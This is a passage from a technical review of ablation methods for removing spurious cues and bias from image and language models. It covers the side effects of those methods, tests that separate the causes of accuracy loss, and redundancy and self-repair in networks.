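| Latents chosen | Change in bias | Change in name accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By effect, on names and gender | −6.1% | +0.8% |
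| By effect, on names and race | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| By correlation, on professions and race | Little improvement | −14.5% |

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition use separate mechanisms. The race result supports this, since bias fell by a third with a small loss of accuracy. The gender result is less persuasive because gender bias didn't change for most professions, and we would expect an edit that barely changes the bias to leave recognition intact too.

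However, ablating only the latents that ranked high by both methods could raise racial bias by more than 95%. In another task, the model had to name the education each profession requires, with R taken from US employment statistics. Ablating latents chosen by effect increased the mismatch by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost everything, while ablating latents chosen by correlation reduced it by 30.7%. The successful race edit also had mixed results across professions, making answers more even for engineers and sheriffs but less even for janitors and carpenters. Ablating latents instead of whole components evidently doesn't remove the need to choose the right ranking for each task.

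### Latents in image embeddings

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the final representations of two older image networks, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. They ranked latents by the correlation between their activation and the cue's presence, zeroed the top 1%, and passed the reconstruction to the unchanged classifier. They tested this on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin tumours in which half of the benign cases, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, include a coloured bandage.

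The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent with 25 labelled images per group. The comparison method, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains the last layer.

| Network and task | Unedited | Latents zeroed | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-50, skin tumours | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 |
| AlexNet, skin tumours | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 |

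Removal produced a large gain on skin tumours with ResNet-50 and needed few labels. With 200 images per group, retraining nearly matched removal in ResNet-50 and beat it by about seven points on both tasks in AlexNet. Each test group has only 100 images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Accuracy stayed roughly constant until the researchers had zeroed more than 70% of the latents. They take this as a sign that the cue and the useful features are well separated. The result may equally mean that a two-class task needs very little of the representation.

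### Editing a single weight

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) changes a single weight, the smallest unit possible. The method treats the spurious feature as a hidden class. To find out how the network represents that feature, the researchers copy the network, freeze everything except the last layer, and train the copy to recognise the feature as a class.

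They then score every connection for that class by multiplying its total activation, its total gradient, and the ratio of its gradient entropy to its activation entropy, both measured across classes. This ratio favours connections that are active for few classes but whose weight affects many decisions.

The edit replaces the weight of the top-scoring connection so that the new weight vector is perpendicular to the old one, which cancels the network's ability to detect the feature. If the old weights are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ and only w₁ changes, its new value has to be

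w₁′ = −(w₂² + … + wₙ²) / w₁

For weights of 2, 1 and 1, the new first weight is −(1 + 1)/2 = −1. Changing one weight may still be a drastic edit. If a unit had 2,048 equal weights, the new weight would have to be −2,047 times the old one. Choosing an unusually large weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The full change would also affect any other feature that uses the connection.

Hakemi and colleagues report worst-group results that match or exceed those of existing methods, with negligible harm to other classes. They can also change the weight only part of the way, which is useful because a background sometimes helps, as with gulls, which are more likely to be over the sea. But as with the factual edits that Hase and colleagues studied, successfully editing one weight doesn't mean that the network stores the cue there.

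### Imperfect reconstruction and incomplete removal

The evidence suggests that removing finer units causes fewer side effects. Projecting out a direction did far less damage than zeroing when applied to almost the same heads, and removing latents worked better than removing neurons in both models that Marks and colleagues tested. But with finer units it is easier to leave part of the cue behind, and autoencoders add errors that switching off a head does not.

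Anyone who ablates latents must decide whether to keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error ε. Marks and colleagues keep it, and *SAEBench* adds it back after the ablation. Keeping the error protects the model but also preserves any part of the cue that the autoencoder missed. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms in a grammar test, they severely disrupted the model. Ahsan and colleagues pass only the reconstruction to the classifier, so their edit changes the representation before they zero any latent.

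A dictionary may also lack latents for the cue. Muhamed and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 latents in each of Pythia's general autoencoders. After ablation, 68.2% of the classifier's answers still matched gender, and worst-group accuracy was 48.6%. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy to only 57.1%, because gender remained available in the part of the activations that the latents didn't cover. Further training the same small dictionary on biographies raised worst-group accuracy to 78.8% before retraining and 88.5% after.

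A latent with a clear label may still be inactive on some inputs that the label covers. *SAEBench* describes a problem called absorption, in which a latent for words that start with S is active on 95% of such words but not on the rest, because more specific latents represent the first letter in those cases. A latent for "female" could be inactive on the word "actress" if another latent represents actresses. Ablating the "female" latent would then leave gender information in biographies that contain "actress", and a person reading the texts on which the latent is most active would have no reason to suspect it.

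Two more runs would help separate these errors from the effect of removing the cue. The first replaces the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction but leaves every latent on, which measures the damage done by the autoencoder alone. The second projects out a single gender direction at the same layer. If this simpler edit removes as much bias and loses no more accuracy, the autoencoder is mainly useful for finding cues that people hadn't thought of.

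## Which other abilities are lost, and why

A fall in accuracy after an ablation can have three causes. The network may have lost the spurious cue, which did help on data like its training set. It may have lost a wanted ability that used the same component. Or the ablation may have damaged the network more generally by giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

Only the loss of the cue is unavoidable. It could explain most of the 5% drop on CelebA after COAR-Edit, because a network that ignores gender can no longer use a real clue to hair colour in those photographs. It can't explain TextSpan's losses on the hard photographs in CounterAnimal, because the background is misleading there. The rise in perplexity after Jahan zeroed attention heads could reflect a lost ability, general damage or both, since perplexity alone can't distinguish them.

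### A test that separates the causes

The three causes affect different inputs, so we can tell most cases apart with a few small test sets. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for an image model before and after ablating its background heads. The last three columns show possible outcomes.

| Test | Unedited | Cue lost | Cue and an ability lost | Cue lost, plus general damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
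| Birds on their usual background | 95 | 88 | 88 | 82 |
| The same birds on plain grey | 88 | 88 | 88 | 82 |
| Naming the scenery | 90 | 90 | 60 | 84 |
| Naming furniture | 80 | 80 | 80 | 74 |

If the edit removed only the cue, accuracy on the usual backgrounds should fall to the level the unedited model reached on grey backgrounds, and no further. Grey is an unusual background for a bird, so it is safer to average over several neutral backgrounds. Losing one ability lowers scores only on the tests that need it, here naming the scenery, while general damage lowers scores on all the tests, including the one for furniture.

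General damage affects some abilities more than others. Joniak and Aizawa's pruned versions of BERT lost most of their ability to judge grammar but could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Someone who ran only those two tests might conclude that the deleted weights were specific to grammar.

Changing the replacement value helps distinguish general damage from the loss of a specific ability. Replacing a component's output with the best constant instead of zero should reduce general damage, as Li and Janson's results suggest, but it won't restore a lost ability, because a constant contains no information about the image. Another test is to ablate random components from the same layers until accuracy on furniture falls as much as it did with the selected heads ablated. If accuracy at naming the scenery then falls equally, the loss isn't specific to those heads.

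### Losses outside the tuning set

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* shows how easily a study can miss a lost ability. The researchers first tested CLIP's heads one at a time, then searched for sets of heads whose removal improves retrieval, the task of finding the picture that a caption describes.

The edit is a mild form of ablation. It multiplies a head's attention to the image patches by 0.1, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. If the class token gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to the patches, the edit changes these weights to 0.71 and 0.29.

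To choose the heads, they used 1,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A genetic algorithm, which keeps recombining and mutating the best sets found so far, looked for the set with the highest value of

fitness = average over captions of (similarity to the right image − highest similarity to a wrong image)

A faster version trained an adjustable gate on each head instead. Effective sets usually contained 30% to 40% of the heads.

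The edited models did better on COCO and on Flickr30k, another collection of everyday photographs. The researchers then tested them on ReCoS, a harder benchmark that also contains images of code, sums and text for translation. The table shows the percentage of searches in which a ViT-B model ranked the right image first.

| Images | Unedited | Genetic search | Trained gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine natural subsets, average | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
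| Three non-natural subsets, average | 17.1 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Code | 27.7 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
| Numerical calculation | 21.0 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| Text translation | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

With the genetic search, nearly all of the drop on non-natural images comes from code, where the model lost about a quarter of its correct results. The exact size is uncertain. If each subset had 300 searches, which is consistent with the scores, the drop is 22 searches.

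The researchers suggest that these images differ too much from the tuning photographs, and that CLIP wasn't built to reason about code or arithmetic. The second reason explains why the scores are low, but not why they fell. The edit doesn't seem to have harmed reading in general, since the score on the natural subset that tests text recognition rose from 77.0% to 81.3%.

Keeping a head that helps only with code did not raise the fitness that the search was maximizing. Suppose such a head increases the right image's lead by 0.05 when the images show code and reduces it by 0.001 when they are photographs. On 1,000 photographs, removing the head raises the fitness by 0.001, so the search removes it. It would still do so if one of the 1,000 images showed code. About 20 of them would have to show code before keeping the head gave a higher fitness.

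Testing on new photographs doesn't reveal the problem, because they leave out the same things. For a Chinese version of CLIP, the researchers compared heads chosen on one set of everyday photographs with heads chosen on another. The results typically differed by less than half a point, which the researchers take as a sign of strong generalisation, but neither set contained anything like code.

Adding examples of a task to the tuning set can protect the model's performance on that task, but only if someone thinks of the task in advance. ImageNet classification uses short templates, such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name, which don't resemble COCO's captions. Adding 500 pairs in this style and repeating the search raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points and left retrieval almost as good as before.

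### Written text in images

Written text is hard to handle because it can mislead a model in one task and be essential to another. The word "taxi" on a household object shouldn't change how CLIP classifies the object, but in a photograph of a shop front, the sign may be the best evidence of what the shop sells.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, removed CLIP's sensitivity to text by ablating attention heads. They added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of the class token's attention to the image that fell on the words. The method then goes down the ranking:

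1. Zero the next head's output to the class token, leaving its output to the image patches alone.
2. Skip the head if this doesn't improve accuracy on images with a misleading word.
3. Stop if accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one percentage point, or after ten skips in a row.

The ordinary images came from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the edit. The last column shows how often CLIP correctly identified the word in a picture when given a short list of options.

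| Model | Heads ablated | Misleading word added | Ordinary images | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

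The gains carried over to real photographs of objects with handwritten notes on them, and accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points on the largest of three collections. Ordinary object recognition hardly changed, so general damage was small. Reading got much worse, and the two smallest models lost about half of their reading accuracy. The one-point limit didn't prevent this, because recognising the objects in ImageNet-100 doesn't require reading. Shah and colleagues' edit against misleading text may also have impaired reading.

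Hufe and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence. A text detector finds the words in an image, and a filter blurs them before the image goes to CLIP. On images with misleading words, accuracy was 68.5% for ViT-B, 75.1% for ViT-L and 79.6% for ViT-G. Blurring beat the ablation in all five models, and it changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.3 points.

Blurring doesn't change the model, so a user who wants CLIP to read text can skip that step. Hufe and colleagues reply that blurring adds computation for every image and doesn't help anyone understand the model. Both objections are fair, but neither is a reason to expect better results from ablation.

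The edit makes most sense when users don't need the model to read text. Hufe and colleagues applied it to a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, the edit raised accuracy with misleading text from 62.1% to 81.4%, while accuracy without text stayed at about 84%.

### Evidence that components mix features

Removing even those heads that only read text takes away an ability that people sometimes want CLIP to have. Ablating mixed components also removes information about other features. For example, if a neuron responds to both a background and a bird, ablating it removes information about the bird too.

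Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured this mixing in networks that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. In their training images, a coloured patch appears next to 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, they made a heat map of the parts of the image that influence it most, and computed

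s = average over images of (highlighted area on the patch ÷ total highlighted area)

In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons scoring above 0.7 consistently focused on the patch, while those in the middle of the range focused on the patch in some images and the lesion in others.

Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 lowered accuracy by at most two points in any group. But it raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, the worst group, only from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71%, though the neurons that the new layer used had an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.40 before. So this network has purely spurious neurons that can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but most of the patch's influence doesn't depend on them.

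In ViT-B, a vision transformer, Le and colleagues found no clear set of spurious neurons. The average score was 0.23 for the lesions and 0.14 for Waterbirds. They attribute this result to attention, which lets every layer combine information from the whole image. The measure may also contribute, because the transformer's heat maps were more spread out, and a spread-out map gets a low score whatever the neuron encodes.

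Le and colleagues also froze the ResNet-18 and learned which fifth of its weights to delete, using only training images without a patch. Afterwards the patch hardly affected the network's answers, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%. They conclude that the deleted weights also held information about malignancy, though accuracy could also have fallen because deleting a fifth of the weights damaged the network more generally.

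A third possible cause of the fall is that the edited network can no longer use the patch as a cue. Of the training images without a patch, 20% are malignant, compared with 12% of all training images, so the unedited network could treat a missing patch as mild evidence of cancer. This explanation is less convincing because 20% of the images used to fit the mask were also malignant. Learning a mask of the same size on all the images would show how much of the fall comes from general damage.

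### Mixing caused by pooling

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) attributes much of the mixing in convolutional networks to global average pooling. Each filter in such a network produces a grid of numbers, one for each location in the image. Global average pooling replaces this grid with its average before the final classifier.

Suppose a filter outputs 1 at ten locations on a bird, 1 at twenty locations on water, and 0 at the other 19 locations of a 7 × 7 grid. The classifier receives only the average, 30/49 or about 0.61, so it can't separate the bird's contribution from the water's. Zeroing the filter removes both contributions.

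To test this, Chew and Wang used images that join a handwritten digit (the cue) to a photograph (which determines the label). They replaced each half with the corresponding half of another image and measured how much the network's internal values changed. The photograph's share of the total effect was around 50% for many whole filters, but close to 0% or 100% at many individual locations.

To fix this, they replace the plain average with a weighted one, in which a small attention module sets the weights separately for each image. They train this module and the final classifier on balanced data. The photograph's share of the effect on the network's output rose from 69.9% to 95.2%, compared with 81.6% when they retrained only the classifier. The share was 95.6% in a network trained on data without the correlation.

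The improvement in accuracy was smaller. On Waterbirds, the new module added 1.3 points to the accuracy achieved by retraining the classifier. It had no clear advantage when the cue was the colour of a digit, which covers exactly the same pixels as the digit. Separating locations therefore helps more with backgrounds and patches than with a cue such as gender, which is visible in the same face the network has to classify.

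### The case for single-purpose neurons

Some recent work on language models suggests that mixing is not the normal state of a neuron. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

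The essay also reinterprets an older finding, a neuron in an early image network that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. The article also quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the argument little more than a hunch.

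Using measurements, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder latents (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. By contrast, Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in their occupation classifier.

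*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. It reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

The collateral loss from ablating a neuron depends on everything that neuron does across all inputs. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It does one thing in each case, and arguably the same thing, but ablating it could weaken the model's answers about both computer security and the Bible.

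Ablating a neuron that mainly represents one concept may also remove knowledge of related concepts, and more of it in a small model. Cammarata's essay describes neurons that extend from one concept into neighbouring ones, such as a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller networks, a single neuron covers a broader concept, such as cars of every kind.

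There is also some evidence that neurons are needed more often than the phrase "one main job" suggests. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that must be kept on each token, starting with the most active, for a model's loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so an average neuron in the largest model is needed on about one token in five. The number of neurons needed per token still rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest.

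Even if Cammarata is right, the result provides little evidence about attention heads, which most of the image experiments ablate. A head's output has dozens of dimensions, and Jahan's projections suggest that only a few of them carry the cue.

### Which features survive weight pruning

Engineers also delete weights to make models smaller, without targeting any particular feature. If this pruning destroyed rare features first, unusual abilities would probably be the most fragile.

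Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found the reverse in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They pruned three language models with one to two billion parameters and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations before and after pruning. They counted a latent as surviving if it and a latent in the other autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

When the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B were deleted, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. That edit also did a lot of general damage, raising the model's perplexity from 64 to 333. But the pattern also appeared with a gentler method in Llama 3.2 1B, where 95.7% of the rarest latents and 56.5% of the most frequent ones survived, and perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features share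 many weights with one another, so almost any deletion disturbs them.

Rare latents may also match because both autoencoders in a comparison started from the same random numbers. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their latents, whereas the comparisons before and after pruning often matched more than half. Borobia and colleagues used one reference seed for the comparisons before and after pruning, which suggests that both autoencoders had the same starting point. A latent that is rarely active gets little training and may stay close to where it started, in which case it would match even if pruning had changed what the model represents.

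The study's test doesn't establish how important the lost latents were. Zeroing a surviving latent changed the model's output about as much as zeroing a lost one, with differences of at most 1.2%. But the test replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error. Since a single latent is inactive on most tokens, that error could produce nearly all of the change in both cases. It would be unwise to conclude from this study that ablating part of a model leaves rare abilities intact.

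### Suppressing a cue only when it is present

Permanent ablation affects every input, including those that don't contain the cue. Conditional suppression, one version of which is known as reactive model correction, tries to avoid this by adding a detector. The edited output of a component is

c′ = (1 − g) c + g m

where c is the normal output, m is the replacement value, and g is 1 if the detector finds the cue and 0 otherwise.

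Suppose that ablating the components for a skin patch lowers accuracy by eight points on images without a patch. Conditional suppression, which ablates them only when a detector reports a patch, reduces that loss to 0.4 points if the detector wrongly reports a patch in 5% of those images. But the patch keeps its full influence on the prediction for every image where the detector misses it.

Blurring is conditional suppression applied to the input, since it changes only the regions where a detector finds text. Chew and Wang's attention module is similar, because it reduces the weight of misleading locations separately for each image. The model itself might provide a detector. In ViT-B, Hufe and colleagues found that the top-ranked text head attends more to the image when the image contains words. In a random pair of images, one with an added word and one without, the head attends more to the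 one with the word 88.7% of the time. Some of the apparent errors may be correct detections, because many of the supposedly text-free images contained watermarks.

The approach suits cues that are absent from most inputs, such as patches, stamps and watermarks. Every photograph has a background, and most biographies reveal the subject's gender, so a detector for these cues would nearly always be on and would prevent little of the loss. The approach also doesn't preserve reading, because CLIP needs its text heads exactly when the image contains text. The switch would have to depend on the task instead. For example, one could keep both versions of the model and use the unedited one to read signs.

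Conditional suppression can also create a new dependence on the cue. If the ablation does general damage, it now lowers accuracy only on images with a patch. This would be particularly troubling for a protected attribute. If a detector triggered the ablation only for women's biographies, for example, even slight damage to the model would give women worse predictions.

### Measuring side effects

Perplexity and average accuracy barely change when a model loses an ability that few inputs need, so they are poor tests for this kind of damage. Suppose a model uses some piece of knowledge on one token in 1,000, and an edit lowers the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.05 on those tokens. The average loss rises by 0.001 × ln 10, or 0.0023, which raises a perplexity of 10 to only 10.02.

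A fair report therefore has to include tests aimed at the abilities most at risk. These are some candidates for the two running examples.

| What to test | After removing backgrounds | After removing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate uses of the cue | Naming the scene or the country | Working out whom "she" refers to |
| Closely related abilities | Telling apart many species of bird | Using names and family terms correctly |
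| Inputs unlike the tuning set | Drawings, diagrams and screenshots | Other languages, fiction and code |
| Behaviour without a right answer | Quality of captions | Refusals and the share of usable answers |

Refusals belong on the list because Alam weakened them by ablating only ten or so heads, and no test of knowledge would have revealed this. Results for each test are more informative than their average. For ReCoS, the average would have hidden the fall on code behind gains on photographs. The tests also need enough questions, because with only 100, a fall from 80% to 70% can easily be due to chance.

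It also helps to count how many answers changed. An edit that corrects 5% of a model's answers and makes another 5% wrong leaves accuracy unchanged, even though one answer in ten is different. For a medical classifier, the new errors may matter more than the corrections, and a doctor who has learned when to trust the old model would have to relearn when to trust the edited one.

Researchers should run the same tests on layer-matched random ablations, and should also report results for the best alternative that leaves the model unchanged. Hufe and colleagues included blurring as such an alternative. It was the more accurate defence, and it had no lasting effect on the model's ability to read.

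## Redundancy and self-repair after ablation

Ablation can also leave a spurious feature's influence in place. A researcher may ablate a head that clearly encodes the background and find that the network's answers still depend on the background. Another component may already have been supplying the same information (redundancy), or later components may have changed their output to compensate after the ablation (self-repair). The background may also affect the answers through so many components that ablating any small group of them has little effect.

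Redundant features, thinly spread features and self-repair require different remedies. A redundant feature may keep almost its full effect until the last copy is gone, so one has to find every copy. A thinly spread feature gets weaker with each removal, but eliminating it may require ablating a large part of the network. Self-repair can make components matter that seemed irrelevant in the intact network, so one has to rank the components again after each ablation.

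### Pruning attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed attention heads one at a time in a transformer that translates English into French. Zeroing a head had a statistically significant effect on translation quality for only eight of the 96 heads in the encoder, which reads the English sentence. In four of those eight cases, quality improved.

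They then removed heads from the whole model, starting with the least important according to a gradient-based score. Quality hardly changed until 20% of the heads were gone, and then it fell sharply. A version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another could lose 40%. Most layers, but not all, also worked with a single head. In the worst case, leaving a layer with one head lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points from the full model's 36.

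In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. However, they trained the encoder further while removing the heads, and some functions moved to the remaining heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. We therefore can't infer from this result how many heads a network can lose without retraining.

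A head that can be removed with little effect may have been doing nothing useful, rather than duplicating what other heads do. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model with more heads than hidden features. Keeping roughly one head per feature was enough, and with ordinary attention the extra heads attended to irrelevant tokens.

If a network can lose many heads without performing worse, ablating a few that encode a spurious feature, such as the background, is unlikely to do serious damage. But if other heads encode the same feature, ablating those few may not reduce the network's reliance on it.

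### Two signals for the same background

Suppose two heads respond to water, one with a signal of 2.0 and the other with 1.8, and a later layer passes on only the stronger signal.

| Heads ablated | Output of the later layer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | |
| First | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Second | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 2.0 |

The two heads carry background signals of 2.0 and 1.8, but the later layer uses only the stronger one. Leave-one-out therefore gives the heads scores of 0.2 and 0, which rank both near the bottom, although together they account for the background's whole effect. If the layer added the signals, the scores would be 2.0 and 1.8. Redundant components that write directly into the final sum have additive effects, so ranking by direct contribution can find them.

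Ablating random subsets of components, as COAR does, helps a little. If each run switches off a random 5% of the components, the first head's average effect is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.29, and the second's is 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09. These scores add up to 0.38, still far below the joint effect of 2.0. If each run switched off half of the components, the scores would be 1.1 and 0.9, which add up to 2.0, but a network with half its components missing would hardly work.

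About 250 of the 100,000 random runs would lack both heads, which may be enough to estimate the joint effect of a pair that one already suspects. If there were three copies, only about a dozen runs would lack all of them.

In real image networks, ablating components together also has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) studied a family of networks that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Ablating all the blocks of one type reduced ImageNet accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from ablating each block alone.

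General damage could produce the same pattern, so Kousar and Zia added a control. They took the change that ablating a block makes to the residual stream, shuffled its values, and added the result instead of ablating the block. This disturbs the network by the same amount without removing the block's specific content. The losses from shuffled changes compounded much less, which suggests that the blocks share useful information. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, though, a version of the control reproduced most of the compounding, so general damage may explain those cases.

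### Ablating image models layer by layer

In image models, redundancy seems to depend partly on the training data. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the contributions of whole layers with their averages, working backwards from the last layer, and measured ImageNet accuracy as they went. Accuracy quickly fell to zero after they ablated the last few layers of CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on other image collections. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained on ImageNet, it declined gradually and reached zero only after they had ablated more than half of the layers. Ablating MaxViT's last four layers barely reduced its accuracy.

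The researchers attribute the gradual decline to redundancy, but the decline could also mean that each layer supplies a different small part of the evidence. Self-repair can't explain the decline, because they changed only direct contributions.

These curves describe how the models recognise objects, but the models may store background cues differently. On Waterbirds, ablating ten components removed nearly half of CLIP's worst-group errors but only 31% of DeiT's, 22% of Swin's and 17% of MaxViT's, which fits the curves. DINO's result doesn't fit, because its ImageNet accuracy declined slowly but the ablation removed more than half of its worst-group errors. The comparison also favours the smaller models, since ten components are 15% of those the researchers separated in DINO and DeiT but only 6% to 7% of those in MaxViT and Swin.

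### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known example of self-repair comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced the answer to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

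When the researchers mean-ablated all the name mover heads at once, the difference between the model's scores for the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads now copied the right name. They had expected the model to fail. Of the eight backup heads they identified, four had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, and the other four had attended to the names in different ways.

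Wang and colleagues also tested whether their 26 heads were the whole explanation. They compared the effect of removing the same heads from the full model and from a version with only the 26 heads running. When they chose the heads at random, the two versions behaved alike. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the versions differ by up to 87% of the model's original score difference. Testing random subsets can therefore miss important interactions even in a small, well-studied group of heads.

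A more targeted approach ablates the known heads first, then ranks the rest again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks each remaining component by how much its effect grows after that first ablation. In the example with two water signals, the second head's effect would grow from 0 to 1.8. On the GPT-2 task, the method ranked a backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, versus 66.5% for the best ranking based on the intact network. One could use the same procedure to look for backups of a background head, with images that differ only in their background.

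Further training may strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one name mover head increased as GPT-2 trained on more examples of the task. The evidence is preliminary and covers only that head.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers and called it the Hydra effect. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and proceeded as follows:

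1. Run the prompt and record how much each layer contributes directly to the logit of the top answer, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities.
2. Replace one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and let the later layers react.
3. Record the direct contributions again and add up the changes in the later layers.

After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

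When the researchers ablated earlier layers, changes in attention accounted for more of the response. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers.

Dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, can't be the only cause of self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it produces backup heads, but the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated for ablation.

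### Self-repair of single heads

Factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, and a whole layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text. They tested several models with up to about seven billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They measured

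self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If ablation lowered the logit by the full 0.5, self-repair would be zero.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of all these models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one token to the next. On some tokens, the other components added back more than the head had supplied, so the ablation improved the prediction.

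Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Before computing its answer, a transformer divides the final vector by a scale S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller scale S′ and everything left gets larger. If nothing else reacts,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

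Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the lost 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. In a two-class task, normalisation shouldn't bring back a spurious feature. Apart from any constant term, it multiplies the evidence from the bird and the background by the same factor, which can't change which class scores higher.

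Some neurons cause self-repair because they normally cancel part of an earlier component's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, a self-repair of 0.7.

A few neurons can restore much of an ablated head's direct effect. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but the most important one restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The important neurons differed between prompts, however. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Ablating a fixed list of these neurons along with the head would therefore prevent self-repair only some of the time.

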